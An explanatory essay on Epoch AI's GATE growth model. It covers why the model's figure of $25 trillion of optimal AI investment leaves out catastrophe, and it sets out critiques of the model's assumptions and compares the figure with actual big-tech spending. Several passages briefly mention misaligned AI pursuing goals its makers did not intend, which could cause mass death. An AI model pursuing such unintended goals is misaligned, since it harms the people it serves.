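# AI investment advice from growth models that leave out catastrophe

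## Growth models, planners and what "optimal" investment means

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that optimal investment in artificial intelligence for 2025 was $25 trillion in GATE, a model of AI and the world economy that the research organisation Epoch AI released that March. This is about 24% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Economists use "optimal" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it means what one ought to do. In the everyday sense, the figure would mean that the world spends far too little on AI. Whether it can serve as advice depends on what the model contains. GATE leaves out catastrophe, which here means an AI-caused disaster that kills a large share of humanity or all of it, through accident, misuse or misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not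 intend).

GATE is a growth model, a set of equations that tracks how output, consumption and investment change over time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Economic Growth, Technological Change, and Climate Change* (2018), written as background to that year's economics prize, sets out the standard version. Machines and labour produce output, which people either consume or invest. Investment adds to the stock of machines, part of which wears out every year. Robert Solow, whose 1956 model started the modern literature, assumed that people save a constant share of their income. Others returned to a problem Frank Ramsey had posed in 1928 and gave the choice between consuming and investing to a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses all spending to maximise people's welfare. Optimal investment is then the spending path that scores highest on the model's own measure of welfare,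 given the model's assumptions.

### A planner's choice over two periods

Two dates are enough to see how such a planner reasons. Suppose an economy produces 100 units today and would produce 100 again in 23 years if nobody invested anything extra. Each extra unit invested today yields R units at the later date. If the planner invests I, people consume 100 − I now and 100 + R × I later, and the planner looks for the I that makes this sum as large as possible:

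u(100 − I) + w × u(100 + R × I)

Here u converts consumption into welfare, and w is the weight on later welfare relative to present welfare. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which this weight falls. At 3% a year, welfare 23 years away counts for about half as much as present welfare, so w is about 0.5. With no discounting, w is 1.

Utility curvature, the shape of u, describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists usually measure it with a single number, written as η in GATE and as γ in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra unit to them when the number is 1 (log utility), and cuts it to a quarter when the number is 2.

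The planner keeps investing until the last unit invested lowers welfare today by as much as it raises welfare later. This happens when later consumption is (w × R)^(1/η) times present consumption. Solving for I gives the following amounts out of today's 100 units.

| Return per unit invested (R) | Weight on later welfare (w) | Optimal investment if η = 1 | Optimal investment if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
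| 4 | 1 | 37.5 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 30.0 | 9.3 |

Halving the weight on the future cuts investment by more than half in both columns, and moving from η = 1 to η = 2 has an effect of similar size. The last row is closest to AI because it raises the return fivefold. Investment nearly doubles at η = 1 but hardly changes at η = 2, because people at the later date will be rich anyway and the planner sees little point in making them richer at the expense of poorer people today. If the return rises to 100, the optimum at η = 2 falls to 5.7.

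So a planner's answer can change several-fold depending on numbers that describe values more than technology. Climate economists have faced this problem for decades. Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, reported that the economic cost of one more ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 was $133 in his model at a discount rate of 2.5% and $22 at 5%. His rate applies to money, so it also reflects the expectation that people will be richer later. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concluded that moral values may have to complement scientific measurement here, and that models can translate different value judgements into different policies.

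### Planners, markets and externalities

A planner decides for everybody at once, while in a market each firm and household decides for itself. In a growth model without frictions, both lead to the same path if competition is perfect and prices adjust freely. The paths differ when there are externalities, which are benefits or harms to people other than those who decide on an activity. The 2018 Nobel prize in economics went to two economists who had each built an externality into growth theory. In Paul Romer's work, a firm pays for its own research, but rivals and later inventors can build on the resulting ideas, so firms do less research than a planner would order. William Nordhaus worked on carbon emissions, which warm the whole world while only the emitter gets the energy, so people emit too much.

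AI plausibly involves both kinds. A laboratory that finds a better training method will not capture all the value it creates for others, which keeps private spending below what a planner would choose. But if the laboratory's system caused a catastrophe, its owners and staff would bear only a tiny part of the loss. That pushes private spending above the planner's choice, as long as the planner's equations include the loss.

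### Forecast, benchmark or recommendation

A planner's result is primarily a benchmark for how an economy without market failures would behave if the model had technology and preferences right. Epoch AI's technical paper *GATE* (2025) presents its planner as a benchmark "under minimal market frictions and distortions". It also defends the choice on practical grounds, because using a planner spared the modellers from guessing how the markets for chips and AI systems will be organised.

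Treating the result as a forecast also requires assuming that investors expect the returns in the model, can raise the money, and would keep enough of the proceeds to make the effort worthwhile. The *GATE* paper says that the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if the key markets turn out to be competitive, but warns that research spillovers could bias it substantially upwards. Epoch AI's documentation for the model is more guarded, describing the outputs as conditional forecasts that do not represent the organisation's own expectations. Its 2025 launch post for *GATE* gives the model's immediate allocation of about 20% of world output to AI as an example of an unrealistic prediction.

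To support a recommendation, a model must also include every large cost and benefit of the spending, even those without a market price, because a planner can weigh only what the equations contain. There must be some reason to think that the gap between actual and optimal spending comes from a market failure rather than an error in the model. And someone, presumably governments, must be able to close that gap.

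Nordhaus's climate modelling explicitly separates a baseline with no climate policy from an optimal policy. In the baseline, the price of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide stays at the current world average of roughly $2. Under the optimal policy, it is $35 in 2020. Many people have disputed the $35 figure, but it can be considered as advice because the model includes an equation for the damage that warming does. Without that equation, the optimal carbon price would be zero regardless of how much the planet warmed.

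Potlogea and Ho's position is between a benchmark and a recommendation. They wrote that much larger AI investments "could be justified" and that the simulations should move opinion at least somewhat towards the view that current investment is too low. In the same sentence they added that this has to be weighed against the negative externalities of AI development, which the $25 trillion figure does not include.

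### Putting a danger to life into the planner's units

To weigh a catastrophe against consumption, a planner needs to know how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Models usually express the likelihood as a hazard rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Even a small hazard rate adds up to a large risk if it lasts long enough. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 90% over ten years and about 60% over fifty.

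To measure how bad death is, economists use the value of a life-year, which is what people would pay for one more year of life, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. They infer it from how people trade money against small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the group would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Jones starts from a figure of about that size for a 40-year-old American with perhaps 40 years left, or around $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption.

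A year of life is worth more than everything a person consumes in it because utility is curved, meaning each additional purchase adds less welfare than the one before. A dollar figure for consumption values all of it at the worth of the last few purchases, which hardly matter, but losing a year also means losing food and shelter, which matter enormously. Jones's formula, u(c) / (u′(c) × c), corrects for this by dividing the whole welfare of a year lived at consumption c by what that consumption would be worth if every unit counted only as much as the last. Without curvature, the multiple would be 1.

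At a multiple of 6, a 1% chance of losing the coming year is about as bad for a person as giving up 6% of that year's consumption. Human extinction would also mean losing all later years. The multiple is an American average and would need adjusting before being applied to the whole world, because in Jones's framework it rises as people get richer.

A planner who faces no possibility of mass death doesn't need either number, and GATE uses neither. Here, a model omits catastrophe if AI never destroys output or lives on any path in it. In GATE, automation may stall, and building computing capacity too quickly is expensive. But the human population grows at a preset rate whatever the AI systems do, and more computing power never causes a disaster.

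A growth model can leave out catastrophe without implying that the risk is zero. How much the omission matters depends on whether the model's "optimal" investment is read as a benchmark, a forecast or a recommendation. As a benchmark, it still holds for a world in which AI causes no disaster. As a forecast, it may lose little accuracy, because investors who would bear only a small share of the loss have limited reason to invest less. As a recommendation, it holds only if the risk is negligible, other policies deal with it, or a separate calculation shows that including it would barely change the answer.

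### From takeoff speeds to GATE

GATE grew out of work from 2023 on how fast AI might transform the economy. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He treated AI progress as growth in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would require about 10,000 times as much effective compute, and in the median simulation it took roughly three years. Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations, according to its page *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson was motivated partly by danger. In the full *Takeoff speeds report* he argued that a faster takeoff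 leaves less time to notice warning signs and do useful safety research. He did not include that argument in the model's equations, and he listed "AI kills us all if it's not aligned" among the things his framework could not predict.

The same year, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the case for explosive growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, defining it as GWP rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. One of the nine arguments they considered against explosive growth is the difficulty of alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. If firms cannot trust AI systems, they will deploy fewer of them or keep humans in the key decisions, and the tasks that humans keep will hold back the rest of the economy. If a quarter of tasks stay with humans and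 tasks substitute poorly for one another, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula caps the one-off gain in output at about eightfold. They thought it quite plausible that this would prevent explosive growth, though they judged the objection as a whole unlikely to succeed. Treating misalignment as a possible limit on growth is sensible when the question is whether growth will accelerate, but it leaves out the harm misalignment might do to people.

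Ege Erdil later initiated the GATE project, and Tamay Besiroglu coordinated it. In the 2023 work, spending was an input. Davidson assumed how quickly investment in AI would rise, and Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a saving rate for the economy. GATE's planner chooses the spending, so the model can produce a figure for optimal investment, which neither earlier model could produce.

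## How the GATE model arrives at $25 trillion of AI investment

GATE's planner starts in 2025 with a world economy that produces $110 trillion a year, using 3.6 billion workers and about $450 trillion of buildings, machines and other capital. Every year the planner divides this output among five uses. The budget in *GATE* is:

L × c + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K ≤ Y

Y is output, L is the number of workers and c is consumption per worker, so L × c is total consumption. I_Q is spending on AI chips and the data centres around them, I_H is spending on research into better chips, I_S is spending on research into better algorithms, and I_K is spending on ordinary capital such as factories. AI investment is the sum of I_Q, I_H and I_S, which is $25 trillion in the first year of the default run. The world currently saves about 27% of its output, or $30 trillion, for all investment.

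AI investment raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, and some of the extra output goes back into AI.

### From a dollar to effective compute

At the start, a dollar buys chips that can perform about 10^18 operations a year, an estimate based on Nvidia's H100 processor. Three equations describe how the stock of chips, the quality of chips and the quality of algorithms change:

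dQ/dt = I_q × H − δ × Q

growth rate of H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × I_H^(λ_H)

growth rate of S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × I_S^(λ_S)

In the first line, Q is the computing power of all AI chips, in operations per year, and dQ/dt is how much it changes in a year. H is hardware efficiency, the number of operations per year that a dollar buys. I_q is chip spending minus the extra cost of building quickly. Chips wear out at a rate δ of 30% a year.

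S in the third line is software efficiency, meaning how much a chip achieves with current algorithms compared with those of 2025. The two θ terms are constants that make the equations match recent progress, which the modellers put at 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. The φ terms describe how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The λ terms, both 0.14, describe how much extra spending speeds up research. At that value, spending a hundred times as much on research only about doubles the rate of progress. Progress also slows as efficiency nears a ceiling of 100,000 times the 2025 level for hardware and 10,000 times for software.

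Effective compute is Q × S, apart from a limit on waste heat that matters only at far larger scales. Better algorithms therefore raise the effective compute of every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only the chips bought afterwards.

In the GATE model, the cost of new chips climbs steeply with the speed of expansion, because chip factories take roughly two years to build. At the default settings, adding half of the existing stock within a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and doubling the stock costs 10 times. With the paper's starting values, $200 billion a year, roughly what large AI firms spent in 2024, would add about 1.3 times the existing stock. If all of the $25 trillion went into chips, it would add about 5.4 times. So 125 times as much money would buy about four times as many new chips, and most of the $25 trillion would be a premium for speed.

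### From effective compute to automated tasks

The planner splits effective compute between training AI systems and running them. Training determines f, the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. This share starts at 10% and stays there until the largest training run passes a threshold. It then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in the size of that run, until it reaches 100%.

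The modellers put full automation at 10^36.5 operations, a figure from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution. They also assumed that letting a system work longer on a problem can make up for a training run about 300 times too small. With these and the other default settings, the largest training run must grow a little over 200-fold from its 2025 size before f, the automated share of tasks, starts to rise, and about 200 million-fold before f reaches 100%. Between those two points, each tenfold increase automates another 15% of tasks.

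The planner can make the first 200-fold increase in training compute very quickly, because GATE's starting stock of AI chips can perform 10^28 operations a year, 200 times as many as the largest training run at that time used. Putting nearly all of the world's AI chips into a single run for a year would bring the planner close to the threshold without buying any more. Competing companies cannot do this. Epoch AI defended the assumption of a single continuous run by arguing that a few large laboratories already account for most training compute. But in GATE's own starting values, the largest run uses only 0.5% of the operations the available chips could perform in a year.

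The remaining compute runs AI workers. The number of workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. This requirement rises from 10^15 operations a year on the easiest task to 10^24 on the hardest, somewhat more than a common estimate for the human brain. At 2025 chip prices, an AI worker needs a tenth of a cent's worth of chips on the easiest task, about $30 on a task in the middle, and $1 million on the hardest. Once a system has enough training to do the easy tasks, labour for them becomes practically unlimited.

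### From automated tasks to output

GATE calculates output with three equations:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), over all tasks i from 0 to 1

T_i = L_i + N_i if i ≤ f, and T_i = L_i otherwise

K is ordinary capital, and α, set at 0.35, describes how strongly output responds to it. F is land and other inputs that nobody can make more of, but μ is zero by default, so F drops out. A is the general level of technology, which stays constant. T is the economy's effective labour, which combines the labour T_i on every task. Tasks run from the easiest, at 0, to the hardest, at 1. L_i and N_i are the numbers of people and AI workers on task i, and AI workers can only do tasks up to f. Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives output in terms of people, AI workers and capital.

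The parameter ρ measures how well tasks can substitute for each other. Its default value is −0.65, which is in the middle of published estimates for whole economies. Any negative value means that tasks complement each other, so too little work on one task limits the value of all the others. Economists call the result a Baumol effect, in which the parts of the economy that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending and reduce overall growth.

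To see how much this limits output, suppose there are unlimited AI workers on automated tasks, people move freely to the remaining tasks, and capital stays the same. Output is then (1 − f)^(−1.65) times what it would be without AI. The table compares this with the result for the strongest bottleneck in Epoch AI's suggested range, ρ = −5.

| Share of tasks automated | Output without AI = 1, default ρ of −0.65 | Output without AI = 1, ρ of −5 |
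|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 45 | 6.0 |

These limits rise quickly. Going from 30% to 40% automation within a year raises the limit by 29% at the default setting, and more capital raises output further. Even with very strong bottlenecks, output increases because people move from automated tasks to the ones AI cannot do. At 100% automation, human labor is no longer a bottleneck, and growth depends on how quickly the economy can build chips and machines.

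Higher output then enlarges next year's budget. The planner can buy more chips without cutting consumption, and the process starts again.

### The planner's objective and the search for the best path

The planner chooses all this spending to make the following sum as large as possible:

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

Here t is the number of years since the start and c(t) is consumption per worker in year t. The discount rate β is 5%. Population growth g is 0.25%, which partly offsets the discounting because more people enjoy later consumption. The two rates together halve the weight on welfare about every 15 years. Utility curvature η is 1.45, so doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra unit to 37% of what it was.

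When η is above 1, there is a limit to how much welfare extra consumption can add. Let one unit be the welfare from an extra year's worth of present consumption, all valued at today's marginal utility. Raising consumption without limit for a year then adds only about 2.2 units, while a tenfold increase adds 1.4 and a doubling adds 0.6.

No formula gives the best path directly, so a computer searches for it by gradient descent. It starts with a guess for every year's spending shares and for the split between training and running AI. It calculates total welfare, works out which small changes would raise it, makes them, and repeats until further changes hardly help. The search covers 160 years with five free choices per year, so it adjusts 800 numbers at once. Users see only the first 80 years. The modellers included the other 80 so that the planner would not act as if the world ended after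 year 80.

In the default run, the planner knows from the beginning how much compute full automation requires. Nothing in the search keeps the first year close to actual spending, so investment can jump immediately from $200 billion to $25 trillion. The search can also fail when consumption is very high, because more consumption then adds so little welfare that better and worse paths score almost the same. The modellers added two automatic checks for this, and Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result persists.

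### Why the spending comes so early

Potlogea and Ho attributed the huge early investment to the value of full automation. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. Suppose full automation is ten years away and would be worth all $50 trillion a year. Bringing it forward by a year adds one more year of that income, which is worth about $30 trillion today when discounted at 5% a year. An investor who would receive all the income could spend $25 trillion now and come out ahead if the spending brought full automation forward by ten months or more.

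This captures the intuition, but GATE's planner sees no gain in moving income from workers to the owners of AI, because the model has one representative household. That household benefits when there is more to consume.

A rough calculation with GATE's welfare function gives a similar answer. It assumes that people consume $80 trillion a year until full automation arrives in ten years, and that the $25 trillion comes entirely out of one year's consumption. Giving up that consumption lowers welfare by 0.41 of the units described above. The next table shows how much sooner full automation would have to arrive to make up for this loss.

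| Consumption after full automation | Present value of one extra year of it | Acceleration needed to justify $25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.37 | 13 months |
| 10 times today's | 0.89 | 5.5 months |
| Unlimited | 1.38 | 3.5 months |

With the chip costs above, a planner who spends $25 trillion instead of $200 billion ends the first year with about three times as much hardware. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, that puts the planner six months ahead. A six-month lead is enough to justify the spending if automation makes people ten times richer, but not if it only doubles their consumption.

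Waiting has some advantages, because chips get cheaper and wear out quickly. But the planner cannot wait and then buy everything later, since costs rise steeply when the stock grows too fast. The sacrifice is also smaller than the one assumed in the table. In the default run, much of the money comes from ordinary capital investment instead of consumption, according to Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE*.

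The calculation assumes the planner is certain that more compute will lead to full automation. If the planner thought the chance was only 50%, the required acceleration would double in every row.

### The default results

Potlogea and Ho reported that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in the model's default run. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. They had expected explosive growth in the model, but not so early or under so many settings.

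They also called the 2027 figure "extremely unlikely" to be right. The $25 trillion comes from the same run, in which the spending is worthwhile partly because growth is so rapid. So it is hard to reject the growth forecast as far too aggressive and still treat the investment figure as a good estimate of what the world should spend.

Epoch AI has published several versions of the investment figure. Its March 2025 launch post gave a lower bound for computing capacity alone, saying that investment "may exceed 10% of world GDP", about 50 times the level at the time. The post also said that the model's default run immediately assigns 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to all AI development. The $25 trillion and 24% that Potlogea and Ho gave in June also cover all AI development in one particular run. Rounding explains part of the gap between $20 trillion and $25 trillion, because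 20% of $110 trillion is already $22 trillion. Changes to the settings between March and June may explain the rest, but Epoch AI hasn't said. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) gives the figure as "over a fifth" of yearly output.

So the default figure is between 20% and 24% of GWP. The difference of a few trillion dollars matters much less than the assumptions behind the figure, which critics have attacked for opposite reasons.

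### Superhuman AI

Some critics think GATE makes AI too weak. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote a review for Epoch AI, *Comments from Ryan*, after about three hours with the paper and the online version. He objected that some of the model's assumptions are "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance". He had in mind that AI systems could become much better at AI research as they improve, that they could speed up the construction of chip factories or even find a way to make chips without the existing supply chain, and that the returns to software research could change as algorithms approach their limits. When he ran the online version's 95th-percentile scenario, AI progress was much slower than in his own median forecast.

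The equations partly support him. GATE slows software progress near a ceiling, which addresses the point about limits. But an AI worker in the model can at most replace a person on a task that people already do, so more compute adds more of these workers without giving them abilities that humans lack.

This matters most for research. GATE measures research in dollars, and the modellers argued that this allows for AI doing some of it. But they got λ = 0.14 by multiplying an estimate of 0.4 for human researchers by 0.35, because a larger budget partly pushes up costs instead of buying more research. If AI systems could do the research, a dollar might buy far more of it, yet λ stays fixed throughout a run.

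Potlogea and Ho accepted that the model cannot represent a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without much more hardware or economic growth. In GATE, algorithms can improve that fast only if the whole economy grows by roughly 1,000% a year. The paper also acknowledges that AI may speed up technology in general, which GATE leaves out by holding its technology term, A, constant. The modellers left this effect out partly because including it often produces growth without limit, which their method of maximising welfare cannot easily handle.

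Stronger AI would not necessarily raise optimal investment, because a higher return also makes future people richer, as in the two-period example. And if AI improved quickly without much extra spending, that spending would do less to bring full automation forward.

### Robots and slow adoption

Other critics think that GATE makes AI far too easy to use. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), an episode of their podcast. Before reading the paper, both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand, and reading it hardly changed their minds. Benzell pointed out that output would have to grow that much on average across the whole world, including mines where people still dig by hand. He guessed that AI could do about a quarter of all work without new physical equipment, and that practically all of it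 would have to be automated by 2027 to produce such growth.

GATE's tasks include physical ones, but the model doesn't require robots to do them. Given enough training and chips, an AI system in the model can replace a builder as easily as a translator. Epoch AI said in the launch post that real systems would probably need robots and other equipment. The modellers considered separating physical from mental work but decided there was too little data on robotics to do it well. Benzell thought full automation would require replacing nearly all of today's capital, and Fradkin compared this with electric cars, which are still far from replacing the existing fleet.

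Adoption is also instant in the model. The planner uses AI for a task whenever the benefit exceeds the cost of computing, without having to reorganise a company, change a law or persuade a customer. Fradkin mentioned that, outside the model, politics limits housing construction and medical research may still need clinical trials. The *GATE* paper lists regulation as a possible addition to the model, since governments might not allow AI to replace judges or lawyers.

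These omissions affect the $25 trillion figure, because buying chips in 2025 will bring full automation forward by much less if it also needs billions of robots and years of reorganisation. In the rough calculation above, the spending has to bring full automation forward by about half a year to be worthwhile, even if people become ten times richer. A threefold lead in computing power wouldn't achieve that if robots were the bottleneck.

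### Bottlenecks and the saving rate

Potlogea and Ho concluded from their simulations that Baumol effects are "overrated". Most runs still showed rapid growth when they made tasks much harder to substitute for one another. This may be because output could rise by about a third at 30% automation even at ρ = −5, according to the table of output limits.

But GATE applies a single ρ to every pair of tasks. Benzell objected that the same number must then describe how well trimming a hedge can substitute for pouring a latte. He argued that most pairs of tasks may be fairly good substitutes, while a few essential tasks hold everything else back. An average from past data could then badly understate the bottleneck. GATE also has only one consumer good, which rules out another Baumol effect, in which people might want only so much of whatever AI makes cheap and spend the rest of their money on things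 it cannot make cheaper. The GATE paper lists both simplifications among its limitations. Its simulations therefore show that one kind of bottleneck is weaker than many expected, but they don't test the others.

Fradkin also changed the range of compute over which automation happens. Nobody has good evidence for this setting, but moving it from 55% to 40% of the distance to full automation only delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings that the website allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030. These results are robust only within the range of settings that Epoch AI considered plausible, which doesn't seem to include a world where AI has ordinary economic effects for the next decade.

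Benzell objected mainly to how GATE handles saving. He had advised Besiroglu to let users set the share of output that the economy invests, as older growth models do. He argued that in reality this share depends on government budgets, rivalry between countries and who receives the income. GATE moves nearly all income from workers to owners of capital, who may save very different amounts, but it has a single household with one set of preferences. Competing laboratories would also repeat each other's training runs, so he would divide GATE's training figures by about five.

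A fixed saving rate would probably make GATE better at forecasting, but it would also remove the $25 trillion figure, which arises only because the planner chooses how much to spend. Both economists still thought the model was useful for getting technologists and economists to state their assumptions in a common language.

### New evidence since the launch

When Epoch AI released GATE, it promised a technical paper on the model's predictions "in the near future". Potlogea and Ho's essay appeared three months later, but the technical paper does not seem to have come out. In late November 2026, the documentation still listed an analysis of which settings matter most as a planned release. The January 2026 impact report named calibration with real-world data as further work, and its plans for the year did not include a new version of GATE.

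Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In GATE, the largest training run starts at 5 × 10^25 operations. Even with two years of algorithmic progress at 70% a year, a run of 10^26 operations would fall far short of the point where GATE's automated share begins to rise.

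This suggests that GATE's default settings give too much weight to chips. It doesn't refute GATE's basic approach, because effective compute already includes algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, compared with 1.7-fold at the start of GATE. At the sixfold rate, software would reach GATE's ceiling of 10,000 times the 2025 level in about five years, so either progress will slow sharply or the ceiling is too low.

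Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. GATE doesn't model this, because its compute only trains and runs AI systems, while research uses money. Greenblatt had noticed the same gap in his review, estimating that more compute was going into research than into training or useful work. Including research compute would give the planner another reason to buy chips early. Faster algorithmic progress would give it less reason to, since automation would come sooner even without the extra spending. Epoch AI has not published a run that combines the two, so it is unclear whether the newer evidence would put the optimal investment above or below $25 trillion.

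## Does the gap between the model and actual spending show under-investment?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to a Financial Times count in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. GATE's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI that year, 61 times as much. The four companies' October guidance for 2026 was $720 billion to $740 billion, of which they had already spent more than $515 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. GATE's figure for 2025 is still about 34 times their planned spending for 2026.

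### Counting actual AI investment

These totals don't measure quite the same thing as AI investment in GATE. They include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and they leave out researchers' salaries and everything that Chinese companies spend.

Spending totals for the same four companies also differ. The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* lists company figures for 2025 that add up to $360 billion, although it also gives the total of $410 billion. Most of the difference probably comes from Microsoft. The $65 billion listed for Microsoft matches the company's accounts for the year to June 2025, which leave out the second half of the calendar year.

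*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives figures that help separate AI spending from other spending. It adds Oracle to the four companies and finds that the five spent $155 billion in 2022, before the AI boom, much of it on things like cloud services, logistics and offices. In 2025 the five spent $381 billion, or $226 billion more, and xAI and four smaller data-centre companies spent another $38 billion. For 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of $828 billion, which adds SpaceX, now including xAI, to the original four and uses the top of each company's range.

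| What is counted | Amount | GATE's $25 trillion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, 2025 | $410 billion | 61 |
| Five companies including Oracle, 2025, minus their 2022 spending | $226 billion | 111 |
| Four companies, 2026 guidance | $720–740 billion | 34 |
| Four companies and SpaceX, 2026, upper end | $828 billion | 30 |
| Five companies including Oracle, 2027, estimate by Wachter and Wachter | $1,090 billion | 23 |

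The gap is so large that the choice of measure matters little. The four companies plan to spend about 0.7% of GWP in 2026, compared with 24% in the model.

But the gap is much smaller in chips than in dollars. At GATE's chip costs, $25 trillion buys only about four times as many new chips in the first year as $200 billion. Companies spent $410 billion in 2025, so the planner would add less than four times as much new computing power as they did. Advising the world to spend 61 times as much therefore amounts to advising it to build up to four times as many AI chips this year, at almost any price.

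Many investors worry that companies are spending too much. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value on 30 October 2026, which Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed partly to AI spending and partly to a weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel. One day's fall is weak evidence about the right level of investment, but it suggests that companies may find it hard to raise much more money. Fitzgerald calculated that the four companies had $62 billion of cash left after capital spending over the previous twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier.

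### Epoch AI's explanations for the gap

Potlogea and Ho wrote in June 2025 that if GATE is even close to right, current AI investment is too conservative and talk of a bubble is mistaken. They then asked why nobody was investing $25 trillion, and said they had no clear answer. Their possible explanations have very different implications for whether the world under-invests.

Some explanations for the gap would mean that it does show under-investment. AI companies may capture only a small part of the benefits they create. Investors may also avoid bets whose odds they can't estimate, expect the future to resemble the past, or copy each other. In all these cases, a planner with better information or broader aims would spend more.

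Other explanations concern the returns that investors expect. Governments might restrict the use of AI or tax unusually high profits from it, and investors who expect this will spend less. Whether that is a mistake from society's point of view depends on the governments' reasons, since a tax that only raises revenue could discourage useful projects, while a restriction that prevents accidents could discourage harmful ones.

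The remaining explanations count against the model. Physical tasks may be expensive to automate because they need robots, and GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see. If so, investors are right to ignore the $25 trillion figure.

The list does not include a risk of catastrophe, although such a risk could be a reason for the regulation that investors expect. The strength of the simulations as evidence that investment is too low depends largely on which explanations account for most of the gap. Epoch AI built two optional additions to GATE that address some of these explanations.

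### The research wedge

Epoch AI's first addition represents companies that don't capture all the value of their research. It introduces a number ξ, called the R&D wedge, by which the planner divides research spending before judging what it will achieve. In the *GATE* paper's research equations, the growth rate of software efficiency then looks to the planner like this:

perceived growth rate of S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × (I_S / ξ)^(λ_S)

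The same wedge, ξ, applies to research on chips. The planner sees the true effect of research when ξ = 1, but treats each research dollar as if it were ten cents when ξ = 10. The planner also never learns from experience, and sticks to the original plan even when research works better than expected.

When Potlogea and Ho set ξ to 10, initial investment barely changed. They took this as a sign that positive externalities don't fully explain the gap. But a wedge of 10 has only a modest effect in the model, because λ is only 0.14. Dividing the budget by 10 reduces the perceived growth rate by a factor of 10^0.14, or about 1.4. If the value of faster progress stays the same, the planner cuts research spending by about 31%.

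By contrast, a company that keeps a tenth of the value of its research still expects the full technical improvement. With the same λ, it would cut research spending by about 93%. So a wedge of 10 is a poor test of what happens when companies capture 10% of the benefits.

(The paper's printed formula for the marginal return to research also leaves out a factor of 1/ξ. Taken literally, it would make research look about seven times more productive to the planner at ξ = 10. This contradicts the paper's description, so it is probably a slip in the formula.)

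The wedge also doesn't change the return on chips. This is defensible, since a company that buys a chip can charge for its use, while rivals can copy a better algorithm. But even a much stronger wedge might therefore not bring the model's total investment close to the actual level. If the model is right about what chips will earn, investors are passing up enormous private profits, and spillovers from research can't explain why.

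### Uncertainty about automation

The second addition makes the planner unsure how far automation will go. The user specifies several possible relationships between training compute and the share of tasks AI can do. All of them follow the same line at first. One continues to 100%, while the others flatten out at lower levels. The planner gives each a probability and chooses the spending that maximises expected welfare:

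sum over all possibilities of (probability × welfare if that possibility is true)

Potlogea and Ho gave a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to it reaching 100%. The planner has to invest without knowing which is true until it trains a system large enough to pass the 30% mark. At GATE's default settings, this takes a training run more than 4,000 times as large as the largest one at the start of 2025.

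With this uncertainty and a wedge of 10, initial AI investment falls from 24% of GWP to around 15%, or about $16.5 trillion. That is still 40 times what the four companies spent in 2025. A third addition stops workers from moving out of automated tasks. With all three additions, GATE still predicts growth of 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and explosive growth around full automation.

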